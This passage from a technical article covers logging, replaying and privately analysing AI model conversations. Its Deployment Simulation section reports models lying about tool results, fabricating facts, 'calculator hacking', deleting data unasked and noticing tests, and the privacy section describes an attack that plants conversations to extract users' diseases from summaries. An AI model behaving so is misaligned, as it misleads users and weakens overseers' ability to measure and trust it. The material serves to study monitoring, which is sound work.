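| The model's raw output, and what the software made of it | A good answer that the software cut off or misread |
| Changes to memory, orders and accounts | A false note that affects later conversations |
| The customer's later messages, complaints and repeat contacts | A failure that nobody noticed at the time |

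A company that rents its model can log most of this itself, but usually only the provider knows the server, chip and batch size. The company can at least save the provider's request ID so that the provider can look up the rest.

The third row includes the word "actually" because a log should record what one program sent to another, rather than what the programmer intended to send. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Claude recorded a temperature of zero, but the software had left the temperature out of its requests, so the models ran at the provider's default. The same software also supplied a standard decision whenever it couldn't find one in the model's answer, and the logs didn't distinguish these from the model's own decisions.

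The log also has to keep the content itself. A company can save space by storing only a hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text does. It could then tell that a help page had changed since Monday, but it couldn't recover Monday's version. The log must also label missing data, because an empty list of tool calls may mean that the agent used no tools or that the recorder failed.

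*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for each action of an agent. It covers the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources and code involved, and who delegated the task. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later edits or deletions can be detected. Recording took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one test on artificial data, a query for a safety check's decisions returned only correct entries, while 98.7% of the results from a plain text search were irrelevant.

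Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log because its form varies between providers and some contracts may forbid storing it. But in the Claude Code bug of March 2026, the software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which a log with no trace of the reasoning would not have shown. Recording the length of the reasoning at each turn might be a workable compromise.

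### Playing a failure back

Programmers have long used record and replay to debug ordinary software. The recorder saves every input that could vary, and the replay feeds each one back at the same point (*Get Experience from Practice*, 2025). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this to agents by recording the model's answer as one more unpredictable input. It found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replayed exactly. For hosted models, it does not guarantee exact replay and reports how often the replayed actions match.

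The engineer with the refund problem can use the record in three ways:

- **Playback.** The software takes every model answer and tool result from the record. This shows exactly what happened on Monday, but it runs neither the model nor the tools.
- **Rerun with recorded inputs.** The model runs again on Monday's text and Monday's tool results. This shows how likely the failure was under those conditions.
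- **Live rerun.** The model and the tools both run again. This shows what the assistant would do today.

The second method is usually the best for finding a cause. Suppose the engineer reruns the conversation 100 times with Monday's inputs and gets 20 false promises, but gets only 2 after switching to today's help page and keeping everything else from Monday. The old page was very probably a large part of the problem, and the test cost about $4. However, the model may call a tool that it didn't call on Monday, for which the record has no result. Letting that call through would mix Tuesday's data into Monday's conversation, and a call that issues a refund would pay out real money.

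Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes NovaFabric, an open-source recorder that can rerun an agent's program with recorded model answers and tool results. The replay stops with an error if the agent makes a call that has no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused. Tools that could change something run live only if the operator has allowed it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili doesn't claim that the software replays hosted models exactly. Recording added about half a millisecond to each call, plus a fixed 4.56 seconds to each run. The fixed delay would be a nuisance if every short support conversation started a new program, but it hardly matters for an agent that works for an hour.

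Playback also helps to check a repair. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, play back some recorded steps and run the others with new code. In one of their six test cases, an agent issues a refund equal to the order's ID number. The test plays back the model's recorded request, then runs the corrected refund tool to see whether it rejects it. In all six cases, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Playing back every step would not have tested the repair, because the faulty result would come from the record whatever the new code did.

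Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and their tests detected 51. Most of the others made no difference to the recorded request, so no test based on that recording could have detected them. None of the undetected alterations let the original harmful action through. A test built from one recorded failure is therefore good at preventing that failure but poor at catching similar ones. The six agents were also very simple, and the study used simulated models instead of real ones.

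Recording added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB to each step. In a separate trial with a real model on a laptop, calls averaged 3.1 seconds with recording and 3.0 without. That difference is well within normal variation, so speed is not a reason to skip logging.

If an agent edits files, those files must be saved too, since a replay has to start from the same ones. *RippleCP* (2026) saved a coding agent's workspace in 4.38 seconds on average and restored it in 9.69. Each copy took up about 14 MB and didn't include running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves both files and running programs within milliseconds by storing only what has changed since the last copy. Earlier methods took from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds.

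### How much storage the log needs

Suppose a support conversation involves six calls to the model, each with 8,000 tokens of input, or about 32 KB of text. With the answers and tool results, a complete log takes about 200 KB per conversation. Much of this is repeated, because every call contains the same system prompt and help pages, plus the conversation so far. If the company stores each distinct text once and refers to it by its hash, the log might shrink to a tenth of that size.

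*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured such savings on logs from seven popular agent frameworks. Storing repeated content only once made the logs 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and as much could be reconstructed from them as before. By default, the frameworks kept between 0.32 and 5.10 MB for each test task. The next table includes the 5.10 MB figure for comparison.

| What the company keeps | Per conversation | Per day | Total if kept for 30 days |
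|---|---|---|---|
| Each distinct text once | 20 KB | 4 GB | 120 GB |
| The full text of every model call | 200 KB | 40 GB | 1.2 TB |
| As much as the largest framework kept per test task | 5.10 MB | 1 TB | 31 TB |

At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full text would cost about $24 a month, and storing the data in the last row would cost about $600 a month. Both are small compared with the $4,000 a day that the assistant's answers cost.

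Long tasks can exceed this estimate. A framework that saves the whole history after every step stores the earlier steps repeatedly, so the total grows almost with the square of the number of steps. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent that read a 2 KB file 200 times left 323 MB of stored data. The mean task size also matters more than the median when estimating total storage. In a production system that prepares price quotations, the median task left 715 KB, but a tenth of the tasks left more than 81 MB each.

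A larger log isn't necessarily more useful. Two of the frameworks, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, kept almost the same amount per task, 0.32 and 0.33 MB. The researchers could use OpenAI's records to reconstruct exactly what the model had read at each step, but CrewAI's records didn't separate one call from the next. The company should therefore try to reconstruct a few conversations from its log before it needs to.

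The company also has to decide how long to keep its logs. Complaints about the false refund promises take ten days to arrive, so if the company deletes logs after a week, they will be gone when the engineer asks for them. Keeping them for thirty days would cover most such cases. After that, the company could keep only the conversations that drew a complaint and a random sample of the rest for comparison. At 4,000 a day and 200 KB each, the conversations that drew a complaint come to 0.8 GB a day. Customers' privacy will probably limit how long the company can keep logs well before the price of storage does.

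## Replaying recorded traffic on a new model

The log that lets an engineer rerun a failed conversation can also help test a new model before customers use it. The company can reweight the outcomes it has already recorded to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. This uses real customers' reactions, but it works only for simple choices. The company can instead test almost any model by giving it the recorded messages and judging its answers, but it won't have customers' reactions to those answers.

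### Reweighting recorded outcomes

Suppose the support company uses two prompts, one for short answers and one for detailed answers. A router picks one at random, with odds that depend on the topic, and logs the odds each time. The company is considering a rule that would always use the short prompt for delivery questions and the detailed one for refund questions. The log records how customers reacted to the prompt they got, but not how they would have reacted to the other one. *contextual* (2018), which describes a software package for such problems, calls this partial feedback.

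Researchers call the methods for this problem off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, and the data come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. The basic method is inverse propensity scoring:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

For conversation i, xᵢ is the topic, aᵢ is the prompt the router chose, and rᵢ is 1 if the customer complained and 0 if not. The old rule chose that prompt with probability μ, and the new rule would choose it with probability π. The table applies this to one day's traffic.

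| Topic and prompt | Chance under the old rule | Conversations | Complaints | Chance under the new rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, short | 80% | 96,000 | 960 | 100% | 1.25 |
| Delivery, detailed | 20% | 24,000 | 480 | 0% | 0 |
| Refund, short | 75% | 60,000 | 2,160 | 0% | 0 |
| Refund, detailed | 25% | 20,000 | 400 | 100% | 4 |

The weighted complaints come to 960 × 1.25 + 400 × 4 = 2,800, so the new rule should have a complaint rate of 1.4% instead of 2.0%. Without the weights, the company would find 1,360 complaints in the 116,000 conversations that fit the new rule, or 1.2%. This estimate is too low because refund questions, which draw more complaints, make up only 17% of those conversations but 40% of all traffic.

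The margin of error is about 0.09 percentage points, the same as a live test of the new rule with about 70,000 conversations. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) presents such estimates as an alternative to A/B tests, because they don't require deploying the new rule. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) traces the weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The same weighting corrects for unequal sampling when people review conversations. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) uses it to train new rules from logs as well as to evaluate them.

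*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* (2018) warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when the two rules differ greatly. If the router had sent only 1% of refund questions to the detailed prompt, each of those conversations would count 100 times, and the margin would grow to about 0.4 points. If it had sent none, the log would contain no information about that choice. The same is true before the first test of a new system prompt, because no customer has received it. Reweighting is therefore useful only if the company has already randomised among the options.

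*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* finds that it is better to estimate the old rule's probabilities from the log than to use the true ones. If the router happened to send 24% of refund questions to the detailed prompt instead of the intended 25%, using the actual share corrects for the difference. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* shows that when the logs come from several old rules, discarding some of the data can make the ordinary estimate more precise. A rule that rarely made the choices of interest contributes a few conversations with very large weights, which can add more noise than information.

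### Why the weights fail for long answers

In principle, the same formula could compare two language models. The action is then the whole answer, and the weight is the probability that the new model would write exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the old one would. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that small differences per token therefore multiply, and that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the answer's length.

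Suppose the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%, independently from one token to the next. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision. With a log of 200,000 conversations, it shrinks like this:

| Length of the answer | Effective share of the log | Effective number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
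| 25 tokens | 78% | 156,000 |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 74,000 |
| 400 tokens | 1.8% | 3,700 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | 9 |

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried the method on real models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They compared five configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with GPT-5 as the final grader. The effective sample size could fall below 1% of the log. It was only 26% even for a copy of the configuration that produced the log, where every weight should have been 1, so the probabilities they recomputed for the recorded answers were evidently unreliable.

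They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to more than 80%. Contrary to their expectations, the reweighted estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The log contained too few relevant answers. For the configurations that really differed from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the recorded answers resembled what the new configuration would typically write, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70%. If the old prompt always produced long answers, no weighting can show how customers would react to short ones.

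A calibrated LLM judge scoring fresh answers ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. Adding the reweighted log didn't improve on that. The judge scored one deliberately unhelpful configuration far too high, so a company should also have people grade a few of the candidate's own answers. The final grader was GPT-5, so the 94% measures agreement with that model, not with users.

Some recent methods try to avoid the weights. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes an estimator that doesn't need the models' probabilities, for cases where the old and new answers overlap little and human labels are scarce. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on old logs to simulate what would happen under a new agent. Landesberg and Narayan think ordinary reweighting may still work for short outputs, near-identical models and choices among tools. For the support company,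 that would include the choice of when to hand a customer to a human, provided the assistant has made that choice partly at random and logged the probabilities.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, regenerates answers instead of reweighting them. Williams and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
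2. Have the candidate write the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

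Unlike a shadow test, which copies requests as they arrive, a replay can run before the candidate is ready for live servers, and the company can repeat it on the same messages for every new version. However, the messages are older, and the web pages, orders and accounts they refer to may have changed since they were recorded.

The fifth step is the most unusual because safety tests seldom produce a number that later events can prove wrong, such as a forecast of 20 incidents per 100,000 answers. A support company could do the same by writing down how often it expects the new prompt to cause a false refund promise, then counting those promises during the canary release.

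### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned what the model said to users, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the answers. The data excluded business customers, programmers' direct use of the models and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

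The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team registered a first version on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The forecasts for the two preceding releases were entirely retrospective.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 answers.

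| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while testing with prompts that had provoked failures before correctly predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six misses from those prompts were for extremism, where none of the models failed on any of the prompts, so the scores couldn't change. The gap narrows when small changes are included, with 20 of 27 correct for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the earlier prompts.

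Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four of them come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Choosing cases where the rate changed a lot also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because nobody knows which rates those will be until after the release. A company that sees a large change in the forecast wants to know how likely it is to happen. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction and three in the opposite direction.

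Part of this trouble comes from comparing a simulated rate with a real one. The simulation underestimated harassment for both models, at 37.6 incidents per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with the real rate of 56.0 wrongly suggests a sharp fall, while comparing it with GPT-5.2's simulated rate correctly suggests little change. The support company should replay its messages on both prompts and compare the two sets of answers, which cancels much of any bias that affects both.

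Overall, the simulation did not beat the simpler forecast that every rate would stay as it was for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring rule gives most weight to errors that involve many incidents, so the simulation's misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on lying about tools. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. For a minor update, the previous model's real rates may well be the better guide.

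An earlier version of this comparison favoured the simulation more. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues discovered that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simpler forecast look worse than it was. They also corrected a mistake that had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts. The simulation still did better than the difficult-prompt forecasts overall, but by less, and the team doesn't treat that result as confirmed.

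### Environment errors and prompt errors

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, while the old rate would have been about three times too low as an estimate.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people write different messages after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic on GPT-5.4:

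- The model and the messages are then the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rates must come from the environment or from chance.
- Comparing that replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's traffic on GPT-5.4 keeps the environment the same and changes only the messages.

The two errors can partly cancel each other. If a poor environment halves a rate and different messages raise it by half, the forecast is only a quarter too low.

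The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the environment's errors arose mainly because the simulation generated answers with different software from the live product, which they say they have since corrected. It is encouraging that the environment was the larger problem, because engineers can improve it but can't know what users will write next month. Any company can run a simple check first, by replaying the old prompt on last week's messages. If the replay doesn't roughly reproduce last week's recorded failure rate, the company has no reason to trust a replay of the new prompt.

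The age of the messages also matters. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between models, although updates to the system prompt during those weeks confound the comparison. Williams and colleagues drew messages from a long period but now think the most recent ones may be better. A support company preparing for December might still reasonably add some messages from the previous December.

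### Searching for new kinds of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says that its automated search of a simulated deployment would have found it before release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Catching one fairly common failure is weak evidence that the search would catch others. For GPT-5.4, the search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that the search always finds a kind that appears at least ten times, the team concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 answers.

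The searcher also has to recognise a behaviour as a fault. Replaying ordinary conversations on the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would presumably have produced many flattering answers, but whether anyone acted on them would have depended on the searcher's instructions.

Replayed conversations at least look real to the model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

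### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is much harder for an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. The new model can't do its work without responses from the tools, but if the tools are live, it could do the damage the test is supposed to predict. To avoid both problems, OpenAI had another language model write the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

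- the original record of the task, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could actually run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that allowed reading but not changing anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is almost exactly chance. A simulation can pass this test and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so a replay of GPT-5.4's tasks on GPT-5.4 itself is more relevant evidence. In that replay, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use, though the difference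 was only just within the margin of error.

OpenAI has since used the method on its employees' coding tasks before several releases. The table shows the rates of actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The severity scale changed somewhat between releases, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Candidate | Model that judged realism | Simulated version taken for the real one | Severe misbehaviour in the simulation |
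|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 0.01%, the same as for GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | More than for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 0.063%, against 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the ChatGPT part of the method as experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol has the best support, because that model's system card reports that monitoring of OpenAI employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. The same card says OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much, so checking a forecast requires keeping the old version of the measurement running.

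OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on the same 54,218 tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, but the filter can't catch awareness that a model doesn't write down. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the gap in awareness between Astra and that traffic may reflect Astra's habits rather than flaws in the simulation. Even so, replay may gradually lose one of its main advantages if newer models suspect a test more often.

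### What replay leaves out

Replay tests one answer at a time. The earlier answers in each conversation came from the old model, so replay can miss faults that build up over many turns, such as a growing tendency to agree with the user. Simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, but those experiments concerned the rates of these 20 misbehaviours. A support company also can't learn from replay, or from a shadow test, whether short answers lead to more follow-up questions.

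Users also adapt to a new model, giving a more capable one harder tasks and trying new ways around its rules, and a new tool may attract requests that no old log contains. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method can handle such sudden changes. The graders also need to read the model's reasoning to detect many kinds of dishonesty, so they will miss more if future models reason less openly.

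Replay cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages comes from the size of its sample, because a failure that rare has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 replayed messages. Replaying more messages lowers the limit, but only for failures that old messages can trigger.

### Which live tests replay can replace

Replay can replace most of a shadow test for checking the wording of answers from the support company's new prompt. If a search of 30,000 replayed answers finds no false refund promises, it puts the same upper bound on their rate, 1 in 10,000, as 15 clean days of a 1% canary. The replay would take perhaps an afternoon and cost at most $600 at 2 cents an answer, plus the cost of checking the answers. Some of OpenAI's forecasts were far off, so the company should treat this bound as approximate and use the result to reject a bad prompt or shorten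 the canary.

Skipping the canary or later rollout stages would be unwise. A replay doesn't pass through the live servers, so it can't reveal an overload or a routing error like Anthropic's in 2025.

Regenerated answers also cannot replace an A/B test of customers' reactions. Reweighting can replace one only for choices the company already makes at random, such as which of two established prompts should handle refund questions. The company still needs the full A/B test to learn whether a prompt that no customer has seen raises complaints.

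## Keeping users' conversations private while learning from them

The log that is most useful for diagnosing a failure also contains the most information about the customer. To find out why the support assistant promised a refund it wasn't allowed to give, an engineer needs the full text the model received, including the customer's messages, order history and address.

Anthropic met this conflict in 2025, when three bugs made Claude's answers worse. Its engineers had trouble getting access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported as feedback. Anthropic promised better tools, meant to help without sacrificing privacy. Such tools can ease the conflict, but every protection described below also makes some kinds of fault harder to find.

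### Storing less and restricting access

The surest way to protect users' privacy is not to record the text of their conversations. A log's technical fields, such as the model version, active flags and server, reveal little about a customer. Together with a count of complaints, they would be enough to detect a routing error like Anthropic's, but not to explain a false refund promise. Software could record whether each answer promised a refund and then discard the text, but this helps only with questions chosen in advance.

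A company that rents its model also has to consider the provider's copy of users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), business customers' requests and answers normally stay in OpenAI's logs for up to 30 days. Some customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their requests or answers, so it can't look up a failed request afterwards.

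Deleting logs early limits how much a thief or a curious employee could read. At 200,000 conversations a day, a 30-day log holds 6 million and a one-week log holds 1.4 million. But the one-week log would no longer contain the false refund promises by the time customers complained.

The company can also let engineers read only the conversations that customers have reported. This protects other customers' privacy, but leaves the engineers with no ordinary conversations for comparison. Suppose 60% of the reported conversations used an outdated help page. That is strong evidence against the page if only 20% of all conversations used it, but no evidence if 60% did. The company can get the share for all conversations from the technical fields, without reading any conversations. But it has no similar way to find failures that nobody reports.

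### Removing names and other identifiers

Software can replace names, addresses and card numbers with placeholders before anyone reads a log. This keeps reviewers from casually recognizing users, but it can also hide the assistant's errors. If the assistant reveals another customer's address and the software turns every address into "[ADDRESS]", the reviewer can't see that it was the wrong one. Numbered placeholders, such as "[ADDRESS 1]" and "[ADDRESS 2]", would show that the addresses differ.

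Free text can identify people even without any of these details. Suppose one of a company's 2 million customers mentions their town and a wheelchair they ordered. If 1 in 500 customers live in that town, 1 in 500 have ordered a wheelchair, and the two are unrelated, about eight customers fit the description. A further mention of twins or an unusual job might well leave only one. Removing every such detail would also remove much of what the engineer needs to understand the request.

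### Summaries that show only groups

Instead of giving people the conversations, a company can have a model read them and report only what many have in common. Anthropic built an early system of this kind, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
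3. A second model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

Analysts see only the groups and their sizes. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the support company could process a full day's traffic for about $100. Anthropic has used Clio to watch for unexpected problems during launches and to find a network of spam accounts whose conversations looked harmless individually.

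The minimum group size protects individuals but hides rare failures. Suppose the system shows only groups of at least 50 conversations, and a 1% canary handles 2,000 conversations a day. If 0.5% of those conversations contained false refund promises, there would be ten cases a day, so they couldn't form a group until the fifth day. A failure in 1 of 10,000 conversations would take 250 days to reach 50 cases. Even when a group appears, the engineer learns that false promises are occurring but can't see the help page or memory note that caused them.

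Analysts also cannot easily tell when the system has misunderstood a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if analysts ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. The support company should therefore always allow the answer "nothing notable" and test its questions on invented conversations that its staff can read.

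### Attacks on the summaries

Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because its protections depend on models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested those protections against an attacker who knows a few facts about a person and plants conversations designed to make the summaries reveal more. They ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations and added invented medical ones as targets.

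When Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, was used for the first step, the individual summaries still included the user's gender in 53% of cases and the disease in 49%. The prompt's instruction to omit personal information listed names, locations and phone numbers as examples, so the model may not have treated a disease as personal. But a disease combined with an age and a symptom may be enough to identify somebody.

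The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In a dataset of 1,000 conversations, the attack extracted the disease for 17% of targets when Clio used Claude models, and every answer it gave was correct. When Clio used Qwen models, it extracted the disease for 65% of targets, and 98% of its answers were correct. Larger datasets offered more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets whose disease was extracted fell from 26% in a dataset of 1,000 conversations to 2% in one of 100,000.

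Across four families of models, the attack revealed a disease in 163 group descriptions. The model that performs Clio's final check flagged none of these descriptions and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating. Replacing it with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't help. A company shouldn't treat approval by such a checker as evidence that a summary is safe to publish.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its appendix, Anthropic nevertheless considers planting conversations far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because it doesn't announce which period a study covers until afterwards. Random sampling is another strong defence. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, a particular conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, whatever the attacker plants.

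Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now shares its summaries with outside researchers and publishes them, which gives more people a motive and an opportunity to attempt an attack. Before one such release, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users. They identified none, but the exercise assumed an attacker who worked only from published data, so it didn't test attacks that use planted conversations. The support company faces less danger if it keeps its summaries internal, because an attacker who planted conversations would also need to see the summaries.

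### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one conversation. Let M be the method that produces the result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains one extra conversation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

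A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain conversation is in the data. If we ignore δ, the published result can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1 and at most 99.3% when ε is 5.

Companies usually meet the definition by adding random noise. To publish a count with ε at 1, the company adds noise that typically changes the count by about 1.4. This hardly matters for a day of the A/B test, when each arm has about 2,000 complaints and chance alone moves that number by about 44. It matters much more for a canary with three disclosures of private data, because the published count could easily be one or five.

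Protecting privacy removes far more information from descriptions of conversations than from counts. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google's system Urania, which adds noise to how conversations are grouped, to the group sizes and to the counts of keywords from a fixed list. A model then writes each summary from only the most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations. For a test on public conversations, the table shows the share of topics from ordinary summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for all the steps.

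| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Between the very low and high settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. An LLM judge preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this is not very reassuring, because it gave both kinds of summary an average score below 1.4 out of 5.

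Even the "high" setting is a weak guarantee by the definition. It also protects each conversation rather than each customer, so a customer with three conversations is protected only at an ε three times as large. But the guarantee describes the worst case, and even a weak one can hinder a real attack. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania that used Claude models, with ε at 25, 48% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio.

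Google has since used Urania on real users' requests for images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design that starts from the questions analysts want to answer. It sorts conversations into categories and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. Analysts can then ask about combinations that Clio's and Urania's groups don't directly show, such as which complaints go with which prompt. On public chats, its accuracy on factual questions was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, though questions about long sequences of topics remained difficult.

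Differential privacy is designed to make any single conversation nearly invisible in the result. This makes it well suited to publishing complaint rates and common topics, but it can't help an engineer explain a single failure.

### Who is missing from the data

Privacy rules also determine whose conversations a company can study. In their simulation of ChatGPT releases, Williams and colleagues excluded employees, people who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and Temporary Chats, which users can choose for conversations they don't want saved. They also excluded business customers, programmers, and conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process.

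If a share w of conversations is missing, the error in the measured failure rate is

measured rate − true rate = w × (rate among included conversations − rate among missing ones)

Suppose 30% of the support company's customers refuse to let it analyse their conversations. If the assistant fails in 0.5% of the included conversations and 1.5% of the excluded ones, the true failure rate is 0.8%, but the company measures 0.5%. Collecting more conversations from the customers who agreed would reduce the margin of error around 0.5% but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.8%.

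The exclusions in OpenAI's study could well matter, because people may choose a Temporary Chat to discuss their health or a crisis, and some errors, such as misquoting an attached contract, can happen only in conversations with attachments. The forecasts and the real rates used to check them had the same exclusions, so good agreement between them is no evidence about the excluded traffic.

If its privacy rules allow these counts, the support company can partly check for this bias by comparing how often included and excluded customers complain, ask for a human or make contact again. Similar rates would be reassuring, but they wouldn't reveal a fault that customers don't notice.

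### Deletion rules and court orders

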